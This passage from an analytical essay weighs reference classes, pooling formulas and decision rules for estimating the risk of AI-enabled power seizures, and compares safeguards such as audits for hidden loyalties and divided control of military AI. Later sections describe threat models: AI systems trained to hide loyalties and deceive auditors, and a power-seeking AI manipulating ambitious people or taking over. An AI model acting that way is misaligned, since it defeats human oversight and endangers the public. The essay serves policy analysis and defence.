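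His work is a useful precedent for how to pool classes, but his estimate doesn't carry over to power seizures. Humans have never gone extinct, so for several classes he had to use the frequency of something else, such as a car recall. Political scientists have recorded hundreds of coups, so a pool for power seizures at least starts with observed frequencies of one kind of seizure.

### Evidence that combining helps

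In *Model combination and adjustment*, Muehlhauser (2013) recommended weighting several reference classes by relevance, then adjusting the result with whatever else the forecaster knows. He gave the example of a visitor to San Francisco predicting which restaurant she will like. She might combine online reviews, a friend's advice and her own liking for Asian food. If she then eats a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, she should change her forecast, however well she combined the other evidence. AI might be a reason to make a similar adjustment when estimating the chance of a power seizure.

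The post argues from examples and reports no experiment. Muehlhauser cites Nate Silver's method of forecasting elections and the political experts whom Philip Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. His example of a successful causal forecast is the 2004 slowdown in the growth of computer chip speeds. A commenter asked whether anyone had predicted this beforehand. A researcher who looked into it for Muehlhauser found that the industry had warned of the physical causes years earlier, with accurate dates, but kept its official targets for chip speed far too high until 2007.

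Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reviews a competition that IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group put probabilities on hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitics. IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran with thousands of volunteers.

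The project gave some of its volunteers about an hour of training in probability, including how to use comparison classes and how to average estimates. Their Brier scores were 6% to 11% lower than those of untrained volunteers, and the benefit appeared in all four years. The project chose who received the training at random, so differences between the people are unlikely to explain the result. But the training covered several techniques at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of comparison classes.

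The project also asked trained forecasters which of its principles they had used. They labelled 69% of their explanations, and comparison classes were the only principle with a significant positive correlation with accuracy. Kokotajlo suggests this might be because questions with a good comparison class are easier. If so, the result is little evidence that comparison classes help with a question whose best class has no past cases.

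There is more evidence for combining different people's forecasts than for combining reference classes. Teams were 23% more accurate than individuals on average, and the project's pooled forecast beat the control group by 78% in the second year. The evidence that the best forecasters often combine several reference classes is only anecdotal. Different people bring different information, whereas two lists of coups are mostly based on the same newspaper reports.

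The project also "extremized" its pooled forecasts, moving them closer to 0% or 100%. Raising the odds from the equal-weight geometric pool to the power of 1.5, for example, would lower the estimate from 3.3% to 0.6%. Extremizing could make sense if each class contributed independent evidence that coups are rare, but here the low estimate comes almost entirely from one class. An expert told Kokotajlo that even in the tournament the benefit of extremizing may have been a fluke.

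The tournament questions were also much easier than the standard question. They mostly resolved within a year, whereas the standard question covers ten. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. IARPA chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%, so success in the tournament doesn't show that anyone can tell a 0.5% risk from a 3% risk. The forecasters soon learned how they had done, which let them improve and let the project give more weight to the better ones. The tournament supports starting from a comparison class and consulting more than one view, but its results can't determine how much weight each class should get in estimating the risk of a power seizure.

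### Objections to weighting

A weight is at least specific enough to criticise, even if it may only restate the dispute over which reference class to use. A forecaster who gives all states a weight of 78% is claiming that Canada probably has about the same risk as an average state, which is much harder to defend than a general appeal to history. But forecasters can still choose weights to get the forecast they want. With the arithmetic mean, giving all states a weight of 8% produces a forecast of 2%, and raising the weight to 78% produces 15%. A reader of *Multitudinous outside views* who had hoped for guidance on choosing between reference classes offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem by the end of the following year.

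The post's author replied that weights are better than nothing but a good causal model matters more. Relying on a model works for share prices, where traders have tested their models on enormous amounts of data. For power seizures, forecasters can disagree about causes by an even larger factor than about classes, as the earlier comparison of mechanisms showed, so a causal model may only shift the disagreement from classes to causes.

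Overlapping classes create a more technical problem, because weighting them separately can count the same events more than once. Suppose a forecaster starts with Powell and Thyne's list (19%) and rich democracies (0.5%), weighted equally, then adds the Cline Center's list (31%) and Archigos (about 10%) as separate classes with the same weight. The arithmetic mean rises from 9.8% to 15% and the geometric mean from 3.3% to 8.1%, although nobody has discovered any new coups. Freitas-Groff addresses this by making overlapping classes share one weight. If the three lists share half the weight, the results return to 10% and 3.3%. This is easy for three versions of the same list but harder for coups and V-Dem's breakdowns, which have only some events in common.

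Splitting a class causes the opposite problem. A forecaster could divide the richest democracies into three regions of equal size and give each region the same weight as all states, reducing the weight on all states from 50% to 25%. Each region then has only a third of the quiet years, so its Jeffreys estimate rises to about 1.5%, but the arithmetic mean still falls from 9.8% to 5.9%. The way a class is divided can also change its own estimate. Freitas-Groff's class of threatening inventions gives 0.6% if he counts inventions one by one and 6.3% if he groups them into categories, because fewer trials without an extinction are weaker evidence of safety.

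Such divisions have no natural stopping point. As a commenter on *Multitudinous outside views* pointed out, the possible reference classes for a single share price include every subset of the stock market over every period. Nobody can have sensible prior weights for so many classes. People weigh the few that come to mind, and the commenter advised them to widen their uncertainty because those few are a biased selection. A hierarchical model helps somewhat, because splitting a group leaves each part with less data and the model then pulls each part's estimate more strongly toward the average. Someone still has to decide which groups to include in the model.

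Computer scientists have studied a related problem for models that make many predictions, such as medical risk scores. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* notes that two models can both pass every statistical test a researcher applies and still make very different predictions about the same person. It recommends multicalibration, which makes a model's predictions agree with the observed frequencies in many overlapping classes at once, so researchers don't have to choose one class for each person. But multicalibration needs observed outcomes in those classes, and there are none for AI-enabled seizures.

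The most serious objection is the lack of outcomes to test the weights against. A weather forecaster who combines models can learn within weeks which of them deserves more weight. Rejecting a 3% ten-year risk of a coup in favour of a much lower one would require about 100 country-decades without a coup. The 35 or so richest democracies would take almost thirty years to accumulate that many, even if they were fully independent of one another. That would be too late to help anyone decide on safeguards, and AI might have changed the risk several times by then.

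### Limiting the forecaster's freedom

Forecasters can at least fix the weights before they see the rates. One person could write down the classes, the weights and the pooling formula before a second person calculates the rates, so that nobody can adjust a weight after finding the result too high or too low. This safeguard is imperfect here, because anyone who knows enough to choose the classes already knows that coups are rare in rich democracies. Outside scorers could instead rate how closely each class's mechanism matches that of an AI-enabled power seizure, using descriptions that leave out the country, the date and the outcome.

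Forecasters need to choose the formula in advance, just as they do the weights. With equal weights, switching from the geometric to the arithmetic mean triples the estimate, about the same effect as raising the weight on the class of all states from 50% to 80% under the geometric mean. A forecaster who reports only the formula or only the weights hides a choice that can roughly triple the estimate.

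Publishing results for a range of inputs lets readers see which choices matter. Davidson gives a low estimate of 1% and a high estimate of 18% beside his central 8%, lists the weights behind each one, and provides a tool for trying others. For the low estimate, he gives no weight to counting trials by computing power and 20% to general AI being impossible. Someone who thinks those inputs are unreasonable can reject the 1% without rejecting the method. For power seizures, a similar table would vary the weight on all states, the formula, and whether dismantling checks counts as a seizure. The range would be wide, but readers could trace each end to a particular assumption.

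Tests on past technological shocks come closest to showing how well the weights work. A researcher could choose a date just before radio, tanks or military aircraft became common, list the reference classes that someone could have compiled then, pool them with a fixed rule and compare the result with the coups of the next thirty years. Davidson did something similar when he checked whether his method would give absurd forecasts for other technologies. The end of the Cold War, though a political shock, shows how large the errors might be. A forecaster in 1990 using Africa's record since 1950 would have expected a 39% chance of a successful coup per country over ten years, but the rate over the next three decades implies 18%.

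One such test could use the data on armoured vehicles from Choulis and colleagues. A pooling rule based only on income and region might miss the roughly sixfold difference they found in the risk of coup attempts. Researchers would have to choose the technologies before looking at coup outcomes, or they would remember the ones that changed politics and forget the rest. Only a few cases would be suitable, and in all of them people still drove the tanks, flew the aircraft and read out the broadcasts.

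## Deciding on safeguards when the range stays wide

A government choosing a safeguard doesn't always need to know whether the ten-year risk of a seizure is 0.25% or 2.4%. A cheap enough safeguard is worth buying even at 0.25%, and a very expensive one isn't worth buying even at 2.4%. Both figures are defensible for a rich democracy. The Jeffreys formula gives 0.25% for 2,000 country-years without a coup, and the arithmetic mean gives 2.4% if coups in all states get a tenth of the weight.

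### The break-even probability

Suppose a safeguard costs *C* and cuts the probability of a seizure, *p*, by a fraction *r*. If a seizure would cause a loss *L*, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of *r* × *p* × *L*. It is worth buying when:

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

The table applies this to a loss of $1 trillion and a safeguard that prevents one seizure in ten. All the numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured *r* or *L*.

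| Cost | *C*/*L* | Break-even probability | If the risk is 0.25% | If the risk is 2.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | Worth buying | Worth buying |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 1% | Not worth buying | Worth buying |
| $30 billion | 3% | 30% | Not worth buying | Not worth buying |

The safeguard prevents an expected loss of $250 million at the lower risk and $2.4 billion at the higher one. Two forecasters who disagree about reference classes can therefore agree to buy it for $100 million and to refuse it for $30 billion. They need to settle their disagreement only if the price is between $250 million and $2.4 billion.

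In the formula, *p* must be a probability that the safeguard can change. An audit of AI systems would not stop a coup carried out by soldiers with rifles, so *p* for an audit is the probability of an AI-enabled seizure, and the historical record covers only seizures without advanced AI. Someone who estimates that probability at 0.01% should reject even the $100 million audit, however common coups have been. The audit is worth funding only for people who think AI-enabled seizures are at least about half as likely as the lower estimate for ordinary seizures.

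### Decision rules for a range of probabilities

If the price falls in the disputed range, the government needs a rule for acting on imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief as a range rather than a single number.

The simplest rule is to average the range and treat the result as an ordinary probability. The midpoint of 0.25% and 2.4% is about 1.3%, high enough that the government should buy the $1 billion safeguard, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.8%, which is too low. Averaging produces consistent choices, but it brings back the dispute over pooling formulas and hides how far apart the estimates were.

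A more cautious rule is to pick the option with the best worst-case expected value. Without the safeguard, the worst case is a 2.4% risk and an expected loss of $24 billion. With it, the worst case is an expected loss of $22.6 billion, including the safeguard's price, so the government buys it. In this example, the rule uses only the top of the range. Anyone who can get a reference class with a risk estimate above 2.4% added to the range can raise the price the government is willing to pay.

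The worst-case rule doesn't always favour safeguards. Suppose the safeguard might raise the risk of a different kind of seizure by up to one percentage point. The worst case with the safeguard is then a total risk of about 3.2% and an expected loss of $32.6 billion, so the government rejects it.

Under a more permissive rule, the government rejects an option only if some alternative does better at every probability in the range. It would then reject doing nothing when offered the $100 million safeguard, but it could either buy or refuse the $1 billion safeguard, even if the price were halved to $500 million. The rule stays within what the evidence supports, but it doesn't help with the decisions people disagree about.

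It can also permit a series of choices that make no sense together. The philosopher Adam Elga gives the example of two bets on the same event. One loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, while the other wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Someone who puts the event's probability between 30% and 70% may turn down each bet, because each has a negative expected value somewhere in that range. But anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. A government that considers safeguards one at a time could similarly refuse both halves of a package that is worth adopting at every probability. It can avoid this by judging the package as a whole.

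The table shows the highest price a government would pay under each rule for the same 10% reduction in risk.

| Rule | Range of 0.25% to 2.4% | Range of 0.25% to 19% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the two ends | $1.3 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Geometric mean of the odds | $0.8 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Best worst case | $2.4 billion | $19 billion |
| Reject only options that are worse everywhere | Must buy below $0.25 billion, may buy up to $2.4 billion | Must buy below $0.25 billion, may buy up to $19 billion |

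Extending the range to 19%, the figure for coups in all states, raises the highest price worth paying under every rule by a factor of three to eight, but it doesn't change the decision to buy at $100 million.

### The case for giving the problem priority

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue without a precise probability that the risk of AI-enabled power seizure should be a priority, as does 80,000 Hours. Their arguments mostly concern the other terms in the break-even formula.

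80,000 Hours thinks the loss from an AI-enabled power seizure would be very large. It points to the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what a small group can do with unchecked power. It expects people willing to seize a government to have other bad traits. Even a well-meaning ruler would impose a narrower set of values than a whole society holds, and might make their own moral blind spots permanent.

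The loss could be much larger if the resulting regime lasted. Dictators have always had to worry about strikes, uprisings, foreign enemies and their own deaths. If machines did the work and the fighting, people could no longer threaten a ruler by refusing to do either, and AI systems could keep pursuing the ruler's aims after the ruler died.

Suppose a short-lived seizure costs $1 trillion, one that lasts for decades costs $100 trillion, and 30% of seizures last for decades. The average loss is then about $31 trillion, nearly all of it from the long-lasting seizures. At that average loss, the $1 billion safeguard breaks even at a risk of 0.03% and is worth its cost at both ends of the original range. The estimate of how long control would last can therefore matter more to the decision than the choice of reference class.

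The argument from neglect is that the first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than later ones, so each dollar buys a larger *r*. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, and in September 2025 the only public funding round it knew of was a $4 million grant programme. But a problem can also be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it, and 80,000 Hours admits that it's hard to tell how solvable this one is. Forethought is more optimistic and thinks countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them starts now.

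### Objections to the priority argument

A risk range as wide as 0.25% to 19% can justify either accepting or rejecting a safeguard whose price falls inside the disputed range, since supporters will quote the top and opponents the bottom. At prices outside the disputed range, either side may still have good arguments, but it can't rely on the width of the risk range. Under the formula, someone who wants to spend $30 billion on a 10% reduction has to defend a 30% risk or a loss far above $1 trillion, and someone who refuses to spend $100 million on the same reduction has to defend a risk below 0.1%.

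Large stakes can also lead to reasoning like Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness justifies belief in God. As *L* grows, the break-even probability approaches zero. With a loss of $1,000 trillion, the $1 billion safeguard breaks even at 0.001%, and almost any proposal would pass. Proposals to abolish the safeguard would pass too, because there is some tiny chance that the safeguard itself would help create a permanent dictatorship.

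A 0.25% risk, or one in 400, is not tiny by the standards of ordinary insurance. The worry about Pascal applies more to permanent rule over the whole world (0.06% in the earlier example) and to the small part of that probability that any one safeguard removes. A forecaster can leave out these extreme outcomes to check how much the conclusion depends on them. The $100 million safeguard still passes with a loss of $1 trillion, about what a severe recession might cost the United States. A safeguard that passes only when the loss includes thousands of years of world dictatorship relies on the least certain numbers in the calculation.

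Safeguards can also backfire. 80,000 Hours worries that publicity about AI-enabled power grabs could give ambitious people ideas, or convince them that their rivals are already plotting and they should move first. So it advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now without working on it directly. It favors work that plotters can't easily use, such as audits, over detailed descriptions of how a seizure might succeed.

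A safeguard that weakens one potential plotter may strengthen another. Suppose the risk of a power seizure is 0.4% from AI company executives and 0.6% from the head of government. A law that puts AI companies under a minister's supervision might cut the first risk to 0.2% but raise the second to 0.8%, leaving the total at 1%. In an online discussion of Forethought's report, one reader suggested that a leader who believed in the risk might respond by installing allies at the AI companies. Forethought proposes dividing oversight among legislators from all major parties, courts, independent auditors and expert agencies, so that supervision doesn't become a means of seizing power.

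### Human takeover and AI takeover

The hardest objection is that preventing a takeover by humans might make a takeover by AI more likely. A single developer without competitors would have less reason to cut corners on safety, and 80,000 Hours accepts that concentrated power could also reduce the risks of war and of biological weapons. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, which lists global takeover by AI or by a group of humans, including Anthropic's own employees, among the most catastrophic outcomes.

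When Davidson announced Forethought's report online, he wrote that its subject would deserve more work even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A reader replied that this doesn't follow, because if a human takeover ends the race between developers, and that race causes most of the risk of AI takeover, then a human takeover might prevent something ten times worse. Another comment argued on the same grounds that anyone who thinks AI takeover is more than 10% likely should welcome a higher chance of human takeover.

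The argument is easier to check with symbols. Count the loss from an AI takeover as 1 and the loss from a human takeover as *h*. Let *a* be the chance that AI takes over even after a human has, and *b* the chance that AI takes over if someone prevents the human takeover. Preventing it reduces the expected loss when:

*a* + (1 − *a*)*h* > *b*

| Assumption | *h* | *a* | *b* | Loss after a human takeover | Loss if someone prevents it |
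|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rule ends the AI risk | 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The AI risk was already low | 0.1 | 0% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Human rule leaves most of the AI risk | 0.1 | 15% | 20% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Human takeover is as bad as AI takeover | 1 | 0% | 20% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The objection succeeds only in the top row. Much of the online discussion was about which row is realistic. One participant argued that *b* is low. If AI systems seize a country and then hand it to the person who gave the order, they are apparently doing what people tell them, so an AI takeover was never very likely. Another doubted this, arguing that AI systems with their own aims might find a human ruler useful for a while, that the race between countries could continue after the coup, and that a society careless enough to allow a coup in the United States had probably also neglected AI safety.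 The last point raises *b*, which strengthens the objection, but the other two raise *a*, which weakens it.

Davidson replied that preventing human takeover usually also lowers the risk of AI takeover. A plotter would have to train AI systems to hide their loyalties and deceive auditors, then put them in charge of weapons and follow plans that nobody else had checked. The prospect of ruling a country would also make developers race harder. And an AI system that wanted power could offer it to ambitious people and play them off against each other, a tactic he compared to that of the conquistadors. He conceded that one centralised AI project would probably make human takeover more likely and AI takeover less likely, so the trade-off has to be judged separately for each safeguard.

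In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) also rejects the figure of a tenth. He argues that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person, and that people willing to take over are more likely than others to be callous or manipulative. In the version in Forethought's newsletter, he says he leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad. If so, *h* is above 1 and preventing human takeover is always worthwhile. But Forethought labels this a rough research note, and current models' good behaviour is weak evidence about a system that has just seized power against its developers' wishes. Davidson does think, though, that developers might instil most of the right values and fail only on aversion to power-seeking.

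### Sorting the safeguards

The case for a safeguard depends little on the estimated risk of a power seizure if the safeguard is cheap and reversible and also helps against AI takeover. The main proposals compare roughly as follows on these criteria.

| Safeguard | Main costs | Effect on AI takeover risk | Dependence on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Auditors' time and access to trade secrets | Lowers it | Low |
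| Several parties overseeing developers | Slower decisions and more chances for leaks | Probably lowers it | Low to moderate |
| Rules that divide control of military AI | Slower orders and duplicate suppliers | Lowers it | Moderate |
| Keeping soldiers in roles that AI could fill | Possibly a weaker army | Lowers it | High |
| Publishing powerful models for anyone to download | Misuse, and nobody can recall them | Disputed | High |
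| Banning a centralised AI project | More racing between developers | May raise it | High |

Forethought wants auditors to have the training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code, as well as the finished model, because planting a sophisticated loyalty may require unusual techniques that leave traces in those records. If a company won't give outsiders that much access, its own staff could run the deepest checks. An even easier step is to compute a digital fingerprint of each model right after training and store copies of the fingerprint in several places, so that people can later check whether anyone has altered the model.

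For the armed forces, Forethought proposes that no one person should control enough AI systems to stage a coup, and that the systems should come from several independent developers. Requiring several officers to approve each order could be dangerous in a fast-moving war. A government could avoid most of that danger by requiring this approval only for the use of force inside its own borders, where a coup would take place.

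A leader who plans to seize power could remove many of these measures first. If half of all plotters would manage to remove a safeguard that would otherwise prevent 10% of seizures, it prevents only 5%, and its break-even probability doubles. Forethought gives two reasons to expect some lasting effect. A government can't change the terms of its contracts with AI companies on its own, and many leaders might try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so even a removable safeguard might deter them.

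### What governments and companies promised in 2026

On 29 September 2026, six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), they promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, outside auditors, and a committee of independent directors to review the audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027.

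These promises resemble the cheapest safeguards in the table but don't clearly cover power seizures. The controls concern cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. Neither Baker Botts nor Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) mentions a check for loyalty to a particular person. The one-page accord is unenforceable. The companies also choose their own auditors, which is a weakness if the most likely plotter is a chief executive.

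In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules for military AI that would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to stop them, and records of how they select targets. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026)). These provisions would make an illegal order easier to trace, but the cited summary includes no limit on how many weapons one person may command. The office that would test the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

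At the end of November, House and Senate leaders were still negotiating the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Even if the draft becomes law, its effect might be limited. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* notes that the administration has refused to follow some of Congress's earlier instructions on defence, which leaves Congress to rely on budgets, investigations and impeachment. Those powers are of little use during a coup that takes a day.

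The Pentagon asked for about $50 billion to expand production of autonomous weapons from thousands of systems to hundreds of thousands and eventually millions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told officials to look for regulations slowing adoption that he could change without Congress (ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*). At talks in Geneva in November, 128 countries agreed to "elaborate" rules on autonomous weapons by 2028 but not to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*.

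### Which findings would change a decision

More research is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. Suppose a government thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.25% or 2.4%. It would buy the $1 billion safeguard, for an average net gain of $325 million. If it could first learn which figure was right, it would buy the safeguard only if the risk was 2.4%, and its average net gain would rise to $700 million, so the information is worth up to $375 million. For the $100 million safeguard, the information is worth nothing because the government would buy it at either figure.

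The government can't get that information soon, however, because a better base rate for rich democracies would take decades to collect. Research on *r*, the share of seizures the safeguard would prevent, is faster. If the risk is 1%, the $1 billion safeguard breaks even when it prevents one seizure in ten. If the safeguard is a programme of audits, researchers can try it on test models whose loyalties they have hidden as carefully as a real plotter would. If auditors missed nearly all of the hidden loyalties, the government should spend the money on something else, such as buying from several developers.

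Facts about who controls the armed forces could also change a decision, and a legislature can ask for them now. If a president would still need the cooperation of thousands of soldiers to use force inside the country, expensive rules for automated units can wait. But if one office could direct most of the armed drones near the capital, the historical base rate matters much less and there is a strong case for dividing control. If the gap between the best AI developer and its rivals grew from months to years, it would become more urgent to give auditors and legislators access to the best models.

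A government could agree on such triggers in advance and pay for the expensive safeguards only once one is met. Forethought warns that the relevant capabilities could arrive quickly and that the safeguards have to be ready before AI can meaningfully help plotters. If training auditors and negotiating new contracts takes two years, the trigger has to be something that happens at least two years before then.
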